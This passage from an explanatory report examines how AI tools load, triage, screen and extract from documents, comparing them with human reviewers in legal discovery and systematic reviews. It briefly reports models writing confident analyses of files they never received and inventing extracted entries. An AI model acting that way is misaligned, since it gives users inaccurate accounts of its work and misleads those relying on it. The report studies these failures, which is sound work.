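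Ordinary words often imply that something did not happen or does not exist. "The finance director first learned of the payments on 2 April" makes two claims: that the director learned of them that day, which an email can support, and that the director did not know earlier. "Only", "never", "last" and "unprompted" work the same way. A checker who approves the sentence after finding the 2 April email has verified only the first claim.

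### Why references cannot reveal an omission

Adding references to a summary does not make its omissions easier to notice, because the references lead only to sources the summary draws on. If the software misses the email in which the finance director objected to hiring the agent, a checker can open every reference and find nothing wrong.

The remedy is a coverage record, which lists what the software received and how far each item got. For the account of how the company hired the agent, an invented one might look like this:

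| Stage | Emails |
|---|---|
| Received | 100,000 |
| Loaded in full | 98,200 |
| Loaded in part, for example without a scanned attachment | 1,500 |
| Not loaded | 300 |
| Set aside by triage | 89,700 |
| Kept by triage | 10,000 |
| Supplied a passage to the model | 26 |
| Cited in the account | 9 |

The references lead to 9 emails, and the model received text from only 26. If the objection later comes to light, the record also shows where it was missed, which matters because each fault needs a different repair. The objection may have been in one of the 17 emails that the model received but left out of the account, the 9,974 that the search failed to retrieve, or the 89,700 that triage set aside, or it may have been in something that never loaded.

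A coverage record shows everything that could have informed the summary, including material that did not. *AI Document Summaries*, a guide by Lojo on the technology site TechRepublic, cites research from 2024 in which language models often used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. That research concerns older models and gives no failure rate for current ones, but a record of the files received could not reveal such a fault. Lojo advises users to list the details that could change their decision, find them in the originals, and compare them with the summary. The list should not come from the summary, which may omit some of those details.

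### Files that load only in part

The first rows of a coverage record are the easiest to get wrong, because a file in a tool's list of sources may have lost some of its content during import. Toolmakers document many such losses, but a user who has not read the documentation may see nothing unusual in the summary.

Scanned pages are common. A scan is a picture of text, so software must recognise the letters before it can search them. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT extracts only the digital text from uploaded files and discards any images, except on the Enterprise plan. A scanned contract with no text layer would therefore contribute nothing. OpenAI's developer documentation, *File inputs*, describes a different route, which sends both the text and an image of each PDF page to models that can read images. Anthropic's citation feature cannot cite a scan without extractable text, so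 a sentence based on one would have no reference.

Charts and pictures are often lost when AI tools read files other than PDFs. OpenAI's API extracts only the text from Word and PowerPoint files. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models receive anything other than a PDF as plain text, without charts or formatting. OpenAI advises ChatGPT Enterprise users to convert such files to PDF before uploading them. An investigator who uploads a slide deck in its original format may therefore get a summary that covers the caption of a payments graph but not the graph itself.

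Losing footnotes and comments is a particular danger in legal and investigative work, since people put their reservations there. Gemini Notebook does not import footnotes or comments from Google's own file formats. If a lawyer commented "we should not sign this" beside a clause in the agent's contract, the tool would import the clause without the warning. It also imports only the text of web pages and only the transcripts of YouTube videos.

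Spreadsheets can lose rows or whole sheets when they are passed to a model. OpenAI's API reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. If a ledger had 4,000 payments on one sheet, three-quarters of them would never reach the model that answers the question, and a total based on the first 1,000 could still look plausible. OpenAI recommends a different tool for sums and other calculations.

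The evidence on missing sheets is less firm. Lojo, citing Google's developer documentation, reports that the Gemini connection reads only the first sheet of a workbook. *AI Studio's Gemini 3.1 can only see the first tab*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes the same fault in another Google product. However, Google's documentation in early September 2026 did not include this limit, and Gemini Notebook combines several tabs into one source. Such limits change without much notice, so an organisation should test its own set-up. It can put a distinctive sentence in each of a footnote, a comment, a scanned page, the second sheet and the last row of a long table, then ask the tool to find them.

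A model may also answer when no file has loaded. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, its o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time. For the later GPT-5, the figure was 9%. The essay is a weak source because its byline credits the text to Claude, and the test covered missing images rather than missing documents. Still, the result suggests that the loading software should report failures itself, because a model's reply doesn't reliably show that a file is missing.

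### What the provenance record should contain

References and coverage together let a reader check a finished summary. Reconstructing how it came about takes a provenance record, the log behind the output. A sufficient one contains:

- every file, with its origin, date, version and hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file
- the loading result for each file, including any pages, sheets, rows, comments or attachments that the software skipped
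- the triage tool, its criteria and cut-off, and a list of the documents it set aside
- the search behind each answer, and the passages that reached the model
- the exact version of the model, its settings, its full instructions and the time of the run
- the output as the model first produced it, with its references
- each human edit and each reference check, with a name, a time and the result

A link that was correct when the model read a source may later lead to different text, or to nothing. Gemini Notebook updates files from Google Drive every few minutes, and if someone deletes the original, the user can no longer open the source in the notebook. An organisation that keeps a fixed copy of the source with its hash can still show which text the model received.

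It should also keep the first output, because running the same model again may produce a different one. The log of edits also matters because an editor might shorten "may have paid" to "paid", and checking the model's original text would not catch that distortion.

Investigators and intelligence analysts had sourcing standards long before they used language models. In 2020, the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley launched the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which covers online material that may become evidence of international crimes or human rights violations. Investigators who follow it should save an item's web address, the page's underlying code, a full capture of the page, the time of collection, the collector's identity and a hash. They must also document who has handled the item since. This standard identifies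 a file more strictly than most AI tools do, and an investigator could use it unchanged for the first entry in the list.

Intelligence Community Directive 206, the US directive on intelligence sourcing, dates from 2007 and requires analysts to give references for the reporting behind their judgements in the reports they distribute. They must also describe what affects a source's quality and credibility, such as its access to the facts or a possible bias, and, in some products, sum up the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. A pinpoint reference contains no such assessment. In the port case, it would lead the reader to the sales manager's email without showing that the sales manager was competing with the finance director for promotion. Someone who knows the case has to add that, so the provenance record needs another field for source quality.

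Neither standard calls for a record of prompts, model versions or retrieved passages, because both are based on the assumption that a person read the material and can answer questions about it. An analyst can explain in court why an email seemed unimportant, but a language model asked afterwards would generate a new explanation that might not match what happened in the original run. The software therefore has to log the prompts, model version and retrieved passages during the run.

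## Controlled comparisons of triage by machines and people

Deciding whether to use a tool or a team of people takes a controlled comparison of the two on the same documents. A provenance record doesn't help with that decision, because it only lets a reader reconstruct one run of one tool.

In 2011, Grossman and Cormack published a comparison of technology-assisted review with human review, using data from the 2009 public test on 569,034 emails mentioned earlier. They compared the assisted reviews with what the test's official assessors would have achieved by reading the whole collection. The assisted reviews could do better on both recall and precision, although people read only a small fraction of the emails. Results on individual topics ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. The finding contradicted a common assumption among lawyers, who, as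 Grossman describes it, had defended automated review as cheaper than reading everything but less trustworthy.

Lawyers later disagreed about whether people should review the documents that software selects before handing them over. The American lawyer Robert Keeling and three co-authors argued in 2020 that attorney review makes the final set significantly better. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that this review raises precision but lowers recall, and alleged a material error in the 2020 article. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues denied the error in *Humans Against the Machines*. In 2026 the two sides disagreed again, this time about language models.

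### The Redgrave study

Keeling is now co-managing partner of the US law firm Redgrave. In June 2026 he and three co-authors published the firm's comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt. They took the documents from the public Opioid Industry Documents Archive. According to the archive's *Mallinckrodt Litigation Documents*, the full collection includes emails between sales representatives and doctors, sales training materials and submissions to regulators.

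Deciding whether a document was relevant, or "responsive" in lawyers' terms, required legal judgement. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that the document had to contain evidence about whether the company had complied with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, broken them or recklessly disregarded them. A mention of opioids or drug promotion was not enough on its own.

One of the two reviews used aiR, Relativity's language-model tool, to label every document. A lawyer spent about 18 hours on this review. The other review followed established practice, with a team of 24 people using Active Learning, an older Relativity product based on a trained classifier. They read 34,409 documents in the order the software proposed, and later labelled the other 10,595 as well. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that these reviewers,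 who worked for the company, did not know they were part of a study.

To score the two reviews, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the tool's labels and judged 73 of them relevant. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | aiR | Managed review with Active Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
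| Documents marked relevant, out of 1,000 | about 224 | about 120 |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (22.8% to 35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4% to 48.4%) |
| Elusion | 1% | 3% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

Keeling concedes that aiR flagged more documents, but argues that in many high-stakes cases it is worth reading more irrelevant documents to miss fewer relevant ones. Neither his account nor the later reanalysis names the language model inside aiR, so the figures describe the product as it was when Redgrave tested it.

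### The same task for both tools

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis in October 2026. Their main objection is that the two recall figures measure different processes. In the port case, the investigator could pass on every email that the software marks relevant, or could have junior colleagues read those emails and pass on only the ones they accept. Cormack and Grossman call the first process "unfiltered" and the second "filtered". Redgrave had tested Active Learning with the filtered process and aiR with the unfiltered one.

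Because the first-pass reviewers had labelled all 45,004 documents, Cormack and Grossman could calculate what each tool would have achieved either way:

| Recall, by who has the last word | aiR | Active Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |
| The first-pass reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |

The published comparison set aiR's 88%, measured without the first-pass reviewers' filter, against Active Learning's 64%, measured with it. Under the same conditions, Active Learning found more of the 73 relevant documents, about seven more without the filter and about three more with it. Cormack and Grossman conclude that aiR is comparable to the older tool, not superior. Most of the original gap came from the filter. The first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, so no software could score more than about 66% when their rejections were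 final.

The 97.2% makes Active Learning look better than it is, because it counts all 34,409 documents that the software put forward for reading, or 76% of the collection. aiR reached 88% by marking only about 22% of the collection. A party that relied on aiR's labels alone would hand over roughly 10,000 documents, 29% of them relevant, compared with 34,000 under Active Learning, about 9% of them relevant. Cormack and Grossman themselves say that an unfiltered review with Active Learning would probably count as disproportionate because of its cost.

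These figures are also relevant to the earlier disagreement about human screening. When the first-pass reviewers read the documents Active Learning had selected, precision rose from about 9% to 39%, the kind of improvement Keeling had defended, but recall fell from 97% to 64%, the loss Grossman and Cormack had warned about.

A stronger challenge to the language model comes from scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL), a classifier that Cormack and Grossman developed in 2016. It learns from labels on a weighted random sample and estimates how recall and precision change as a reader moves down its ranking. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels, none for documents in the expert's sample, and its results over 20 trials substantially matched aiR's. Preparing the text took less than an hour, and training and running the classifier took eight seconds on an ordinary computer.

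On this task, then, 2,000 labels from junior reviewers could replace the language model. If the managed team reviewed 30 to 40 documents an hour, as its total hours suggest, those labels would take 50 to 65 hours. That is still more human time than the 18 hours spent on aiR, but aiR's advantage is far smaller than in the published comparison of 18 hours with 1,123. The costs are harder to compare because Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much use a subscription covers or what it charges beyond that.

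The tools also differ in how easily a user can trade precision for recall. aiR's scores allow only two practical settings. The strict setting keeps documents with the top two scores. The liberal setting, which produced the 88%, adds borderline documents and those the software failed to analyse. aiR's labels give a user no way to raise recall further, whereas a user of S-CAL can continue down the ranking.

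The study is a limited guide to other cases. Its 45,004 documents were not a random sample of Mallinckrodt's 1.4 million. The press had covered the opioid lawsuits heavily, so a language model could have learned about them in training, an advantage it would not have with the port company's emails. Redgrave has kept its instructions to aiR confidential, so outsiders can rerun the classifiers but not the language-model half of the comparison.

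### Why no reviewer is an infallible standard

Cormack and Grossman's other objection concerns the expert. They measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents that both accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. In the Redgrave sample, the expert accepted 73 documents and the first-pass reviewers about 124, with about 48 in common. At least one side had therefore accepted 149 documents, and the overlap was 48 ÷ 149, or 0.32. The reanalysis sets this beside older results:

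| Whose labels | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Redgrave's expert and aiR, strict setting | 0.421 |
| Redgrave's expert and S-CAL | 0.361 |
| Redgrave's expert and the first-pass reviewers | 0.322 |
| Redgrave's expert and aiR, liberal setting | 0.275 |
| Retired analysts, one compared with each of two others | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| Original reviewers and each of two later teams, on documents for the US Department of Justice | 0.163 and 0.158 |
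| One state archivist at two different times, on three kinds of record | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The disagreement in the Redgrave study was ordinary by these standards. If the researchers had treated the first-pass reviewers' labels as correct, the expert's recall would have been only 39%. Even the archivist, who was compared only with his own earlier decisions, fell well short of an overlap of 1.

aiR's strict setting agreed with the expert better than the human reviewers did, which is a point in the tool's favour that a comparison of recall alone would hide. But the lawyer who wrote aiR's instructions also had an idea of what counted as relevant. If that idea happened to be closer to the expert's than the review team's was, aiR would score higher for a reason that has nothing to do with the technology. One set of instructions and one expert cannot separate the two explanations. S-CAL also agreed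 with the expert better than the reviewers who supplied its labels, presumably because a classifier that learns the general pattern in 2,000 labels will not reproduce each reviewer's individual slips.

The expert also revised some of his own decisions. After the blind reading, the Redgrave team showed him aiR's reasons and quotations for 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had marked relevant, and he changed 10 of them to relevant. The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron adds in *Gen AI TAR* that the expert moved another 6 to borderline. If the 10 changes were right, the expert had originally found 73 of 83 relevant documents. That is a recall of 88%, the same as aiR's when measured against his original decisions.

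Cameron points out that, in the second look, nobody showed the expert arguments against the documents he had accepted. No second expert judged whether aiR's reasons were correct or merely persuasive. Adding the 10 documents to the standard would raise aiR's recall to 74 of 83, or 89%, but all 10 came from a list that aiR had chosen.

The managed review had passed its own validation before the expert's labels showed that it had missed relevant documents. Cameron reports that the team sampled the documents it had set aside, as is usual, and calculated a recall of 100%, whereas the random sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. The reanalysis helps to explain the difference. The software had put forward 97.2% of the relevant documents, so a sample of its discards would contain almost none. Reviewers caused nearly all the loss by rejecting relevant documents that the software had shown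 them, and those rejections were then used to train the classifier. An audit of a filtered process therefore has to sample the reviewers' rejections as well as the software's discards.

### Who made and supported the tools

Relativity sells both tools that Redgrave compared. On its download page for the study, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, the company describes the research as independent and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours. Keeling published his own account on Relativity's blog. Cimplifi, which hosted the data and ran the managed review under Redgrave's supervision, calls itself a neutral participant, though it also sells AI-assisted review.

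Cormack and Grossman also have a stake, because they developed the two classifiers that do best in their reanalysis and have promoted this approach for more than a decade. Their software derives from an open-source program, which makes it easier for others to check.

By early October 2026, the Redgrave authors had apparently not responded publicly to the reanalysis. In *Testing AI's Promise For Large-Scale Document Review*, published on 1 October, Keeling and Hanke (2026) returned to the general question of whether generative AI can make review more efficient and accurate without increasing risk.

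### Language models that screen research papers

Systematic reviewers sort research papers in much the same way. They search databases broadly, screen the title and abstract of every result, and read the full text of the papers that pass. Medical researchers usually report recall together with specificity, the share of irrelevant papers that the screener rejects.

The most favourable large comparison with people concerns otto-SR, a workflow built on language models. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes four tests of it, two of them against graduate-level researchers. In the screening test, on 32,357 records from five published reviews, the paper reports recall of 96.7% for otto-SR and 81.7% for the researchers, with almost the same specificity (97.9% and 98.1%). At these rates, in a review with 100 relevant papers among 10,000, otto-SR would find 97 of the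 relevant papers and keep 208 irrelevant ones, while the researchers would find 82 and keep 188.

The second test covered the next step, copying facts and figures from the chosen studies. otto-SR was correct on 93.1% of 4,495 data points from 495 studies, and the researchers on 79.7%. In a third test, of judgements about each study's risk of bias, agreement with the reference standard was high for two of the three scoring systems and lower for the other.

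In the last test, which was the closest to real use, the team had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of medical reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Two people checked every discrepancy. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have appeared after the original searches. With the new studies included and checked, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost one.

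These are strong results, but the screening test used the original reviewers' final decisions as its reference standard. If those reviewers had overlooked an eligible paper, finding it would count as an error for otto-SR. The Cochrane test suggests that such oversights happen, which is why the human checking of discrepancies matters. The abstract does not name the language models involved, so the figures cannot be used to assess any particular model.

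In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three topics in materials science. For each topic, domain experts had labelled between 200 and 440 papers. The models received one title and abstract at a time. For all five proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average of recall and specificity was at least 93% on every topic. Results for the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, varied more, with an average above 90% in 13 of their 18 tests.

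For GPT-5.6 Sol, Li and colleagues also give two scores that combine recall (*R*) and precision (*P*) with different weights:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

F2 = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

Solving the two equations for *R* gives a recall of roughly 94% for papers on machine learning in concrete research, 98% for simulations of water and ions in tiny pores, and 88% for lithium extraction with one family of materials. The lithium figure is the least certain because GPT-5.6 Sol marked only 15 of the 2,533 papers on that topic as relevant. The labelled set therefore probably contained no more than about 17 relevant papers, and missing one would lower recall by about six percentage points.

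Screening 10,000 records with GPT-5.6 Sol would take about three and a half minutes and cost about $41, whereas a person reading two abstracts a minute would need about 83 hours. Li and colleagues also used the model to search for papers containing data on the density of silicate glass. It selected 205 papers, while a dataset that researchers had compiled by hand contained 48 from the same publisher. But the 205 papers were selected by the model's own decisions, unlike the extra studies in the Cochrane test, so some may not contain usable data.

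### A test with much lower recall

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, found lower recall for both people and recent models when screening research on what people's gaze means to others. A study could qualify even if it did not use the word "gaze" in that sense, and an eye-tracking study could be excluded because it did not address social meaning. Screeners had to work out how each study treated gaze, sometimes from an abstract that did not make this clear.

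The researchers started with 1,131 records that had passed a title check. The lead author screened all of them, and four trained psychology students divided the same records among themselves. In March 2026, the team then ran the records through three models in their ordinary chat interfaces, for seven runs in total. The same criteria applied to the people and the models, and unclear cases counted as kept.

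The team retrieved the full text of any record that at least one of four chosen workflows had kept: the lead author's, the students', one run of GPT-5.4 and one of Gemini 3. It obtained 859 papers, and the lead author judged 316 eligible. The recall figures below are shares of those 316:

| Workflow | Records kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author, student team, and two runs of GPT-5.4, in files of about 100 records | 42.2% to 45.0% | 82.3% to 82.9% |
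| GPT-5.4, ten records at a time | 44.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 34.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in files of about 100 | 56.7% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3, in files of about 100 | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59.0% | 66.1% |

The true figures could be lower, because nobody read the full text of the 209 records that all four workflows had rejected, and the team could not obtain another 63 papers. The lead author had also screened the same records herself before deciding which papers were eligible, which could have favoured her earlier choices. The comparison does not support a general claim that language models screen better than people. The models' best runs matched the human workflows, and keeping more records did not guarantee better recall. Gemini 3, given files of about 100 records, kept more than any other workflow but found fewer eligible studies than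 the students did.

### Why recall varies so much

Human recall was about 82% in both the otto-SR and the gaze comparison, while the machines' recall ranged from 66% to 97%. Some of that spread may come from how much text a model receives at once. GPT-5.4's recall was 82.6% with files of about 100 records but 66.8% with a single file of 1,131, which meant about 50 more missed studies. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop. However, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with ten records at a time than with 100. Figalová and colleagues did not design the runs to isolate the effect of batch size, but the pattern is a good reason to test it before a review begins.

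Different models also make different trades between missing relevant papers and keeping irrelevant ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) summarises a 2024 test of two older models on two reviews:

| Review | Model | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,381 papers | GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | 70.9% |
| 1,381 papers | GPT-4 | 80.6% | 99.6% |
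| 3,146 papers | GPT-3.5 | 95.8% | 11.6% |
| 3,146 papers | GPT-4 | 87.5% | 85.5% |

GPT-3.5 had the higher recall both times, but on the larger review it kept 88% of the irrelevant papers, so the reviewers still had nearly all their work to do. In another 2024 test, on more than 24,000 records from six clinical reviews, GPT-4 reached a recall of only 76%. These models are old, so their results should not count against current ones. The same source reports a 2026 test in which Gemini 3 Flash did best, at a twenty-fifth of GPT-5.2's cost per abstract. It had 91% accuracy and an F1 score of 81.6%, but neither score shows how many relevant papers it missed.

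The topic also seems to matter, since GPT-3.5's specificity was 70.9% on one review and 11.6% on the other. Relevance is easier to recognise when it depends on a named material or method than on how a study interprets gaze. The Redgrave test resembled the gaze review in this respect, because a document could easily be about opioid sales and still be irrelevant. In the port case, a model would probably find emails that mention the agent more reliably than emails that show what the directors suspected about him.

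Changing a model's instructions can shift the balance between recall and precision. A model should have higher recall when told to keep unclear cases than when told to keep only clear matches. Figalová and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes to the wording, the answer scale or the cut-off altered the results. They did not vary the wording themselves, and GPT-5.4 had helped to write the instructions that all three models received. Readers cannot tell from the comparison whether this gave GPT-5.4 an advantage.

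Some of the spread also comes from differences in what the studies count as a correct answer. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at seven papers on multi-step screening systems. Three took their standard from systematic reviews, and the other four used one the researchers had made themselves. Li and colleagues scored models against experts who had applied the same written criteria to the same papers. The gaze study scored models against decisions based on the full text, some of which may have depended on details missing from the abstract. A model could therefore make equally sensible decisions in both studies and score lower in the gaze study.

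Similar recall can also hide differences between runs of a single model. Two runs of GPT-5.4 on the gaze records, with identical files and instructions, had nearly the same recall but disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records. These included 29 eligible studies that only one of the runs kept.

Because of that instability, keeping every record that either run kept would have raised recall from about 83% to 87%, and the reviewers would have had to read only 47 more papers than after an average single run. Figalová and colleagues cite larger studies in which pairing a person with a model, or one model with another, also improved recall, though the gain varied by review. Other researchers accept a machine's decision only when several models agree and send the rest to a person. This reduces the reading, but someone still needs to check a random sample of the agreed rejections, because no one would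 otherwise see a relevant paper that every model rejected.

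## Controlled tests of extraction, summaries and references

After screening, a systematic reviewer does data extraction, which means copying facts from each chosen study into a table. These include how many people took part, what treatment they received and how they fared. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on using generative AI in literature reviews, warns that a single wrong or missing figure can go unnoticed and corrupt a meta-analysis, the calculation that pools the results of many studies.

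### Extraction by a model, checked by a person

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran their comparison inside six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one group, Claude extracted the data and a human reviewer verified them. In the other, people did all the work. Adjudicators who did not know which group had produced which answer then judged the differences. The reviews supplied 9,341 data elements from 63 studies:

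| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors (95% interval) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.8%) | 2.7% (2.4% to 3.1%) |

The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the team found it hard to track time consistently. The most common error in both groups was a missed item.

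The assisted method did at least as well as the traditional one, but both left errors in the extracted data. The average study had about 148 data elements, so a major error rate of 2.5% means nearly four major errors per study, even after a person had checked the model's work. The figures measure Claude and its human checker together. They do not show how many errors Claude made before the check, so they cannot justify dropping the check.

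The two methods gave matching answers for 77.2% of the elements and different answers for 22.8%. Their error rates, 9.0% and 11.0%, add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the elements the answers differed and the adjudicators marked neither as wrong. For example, two people can describe a study's entry criteria differently and both be right. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying such cases took subjective judgement. The preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that using a language model can improve accuracy, but the published version claims only that AI assistance may be a viable and more efficient alternative.

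The Claude versions in this study, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. A Canadian team plans a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 trials of treatments for children, and published its protocol in June 2026 as *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). The protocol sorts errors by their likely effect on the review:

- An inconsequential error, such as a missing detail in the entry criteria, would most likely not affect how anyone interprets the data.
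- A minor error, such as a small slip in rounding, might or might not.
- A major error, such as a fabricated figure or one assigned to the wrong group, would lead to inaccurate conclusions if nobody corrected it.

The team will also repeat some extractions after a week and after a month, and test whether the model can find its own mistakes. The adjudicator will examine only the elements on which the two methods disagree, so nobody will notice if both copy the same wrong number.

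### Results with other tools

Results from other tests vary widely. The most favourable large test is *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, which compared AI extraction with tables that people had completed for earlier reviews. Across 51,352 data points, the AI supplied a median of 92% of the facts it should have found, and a median of 100% of those it supplied were correct. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, mean accuracy was 72.9%, and the tool made at least one error in extracting every study. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, by Mishra, Vats and Wang, found seven relevant studies published since January 2025. Accuracy in these studies was generally high but fell to between 37.0% and 66.7% on some extraction tasks involving regulatory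 documents and clinical trials.

Several teams have tested Elicit, a commercial research tool that fills in a table from a set of papers and links each entry to its source. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared its entries with a human reviewer's in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. Elicit gave more information than the reviewer in 29.3% of cases and equal information in 20.7%. The two were partially equal in 45.7%, and Elicit's entry deviated from the reviewer's in 4.3%. These categories measure agreement with one person, so "more" could mean that the reviewer missed something or that Elicit added something nobody needed.

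*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) used a better standard, a consensus on the correct value for each of 602 data points. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the human reviewers 86.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two are equally good. To show that, researchers need a non-inferiority trial, which sets in advance how much worse the new method may be and tests whether it stays within that margin.

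Elicit cites such a trial in its marketing. The company says its tool matched experienced human reviewers in a randomised comparison on 5,100 data points, with a hallucination rate of 1.0%. The announcement doesn't give the margin or the rate of omissions, which were the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. IntuitionLabs' *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026) describes a February 2026 preprint that may report the same trial. In it, people using Elicit on 50 trials of treatments for chronic disease finished an average of 24.8 minutes sooner than people working alone, by their own timing. The company's figure is weaker evidence than the adjudicated comparison until an independent reader can match it to a published method.

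In Gartlehner and colleagues' design, a person checks entries that the model has already filled in. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, instead proposes having one person and one AI tool extract the data separately, then having a second person compare the results. This way, the model does not influence the first person's reading. In their test, Elicit and ChatGPT both scored between 88.8% and 92.2% for precision and recall, but the researchers found seven invented entries, 4% of the data extracted. An invented entry would at least differ from the human's entry for the same item, which gives the second person a reason to open the paper.

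*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers extracted data with and without a specialised model's suggestions. Accuracy was 0.85 with the suggestions and 0.80 without, and the average time per task fell from 114 seconds to 83. With only two participants, the result may depend as much on them as on the model.

### Which facts go wrong, and why

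Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, show most clearly how errors depend on the kind of fact. They gave 58 clinical trials to three models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini. Two trained researchers had prepared the correct answers, with help from medical experts. The models worked once from generic instructions and once from instructions that named the outcomes each review needed. Recall ranged as follows across the three models:

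| Kind of data | Generic instructions | Tailored instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 21% to 45% | 38% to 76% |
| Quality of the study's methods | 70% to 76% | 73% to 78% |
| Basic information about the study | 52% to 75% | 76% to 84% |

Missing entries made up 87.8% of all errors and wrong values 10.3%. Most of the rest were too vague, such as "randomized" in place of a detailed description of how the trial assigned patients. A model did the scoring, but two people rechecked 900 entries and agreed with it 96% of the time. All three models are well behind the current ones, so the finding that most errors were missing entries is more useful than the exact percentages.

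The wrong values suggest why statistical results are hard to extract. One model gave the size of a trial's control group as 32 instead of 17. Another entry gave the share of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the treated group (5%), which the reviewers needed. In a third, the model listed separate measurements of bone density instead of the combined average. A trial has one title and one or a few countries, but it may report blood pressure for two groups at four times, with an average and a margin of error for each. To pick the right number, the extractor has to match the group, the time and the measure, and sometimes do a calculation.

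Results also tend to appear in tables, where the meaning of a number depends on its row and column headings. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a test on studies of vaccine costs, the AI platform did markedly better with facts from running text than from tables. Scoring makes the gap look wider, because a description of the participants can be partly right, but a sample size of 32 is wrong if the correct answer is 17.

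A fact is harder to extract when the source offers several plausible candidates or states it indirectly, and outcomes more often have both problems. Numbers are not difficult in themselves. The tool tested in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* made no mistakes with participants' heights and weights. Its worst result, 57.6%, was for the time between a coronavirus infection and joining the study, which authors can express in many ways. Similarly, the tool in the health economics case study got 25.4% of cost figures wrong, the highest share for any type of data, but overall it was more accurate on patients' use of healthcare (84.2%) than on the basic characteristics of the studies (62.8%).

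In the port case, the agent's invoice might show a fee, a tax, a total and an outstanding balance. If the spreadsheet has a column headed "amount", any of them would be a defensible entry. *EviStreams* (2026), which describes a platform for medical reviewers, reports that in a test of three families of frontier models on four collections of clinical papers, the definition of each field affected quality far more than the choice of model. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak's results are consistent with this finding. Tailored instructions raised recall by an average of about 15 percentage points, combining the three models' answers by 6, and asking a model to review its own answers by only 2. An investigator would probably gain more from changing "amount" to "sum transferred, before bank charges, in the currency of the transfer" than from buying a newer model.

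Some errors come from ambiguity in the source. In the vaccine study, human reviewers had also disagreed with each other on 61.0% of the items the platform got wrong. As in screening, disagreement between two extractors can therefore help identify items that a person should check against the source.

In the test on 51,352 data points, the AI left more gaps in studies with many subgroups, dense data or results that were not statistically significant. If a tool omits treatments' failures more often than their successes, the pooled result will make the treatment look better than it is, even when every number in the table is correct. Reviewers may not realise that an empty cell is an error, because studies often don't report a figure and "not reported" is then the right entry. *GUEST* recommends asking the tool for a quotation or page reference with every value, but this doesn't help with empty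 cells, which have no reference to check.

### Summaries: inventions and omissions

Unlike a table, a summary has no cells to check for gaps, so a checker has to decide what it should contain before counting omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations. Clinicians compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence, looking for statements that the transcript did not support and for material that the notes should have included.

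They rated an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise:

| | Sentences examined | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
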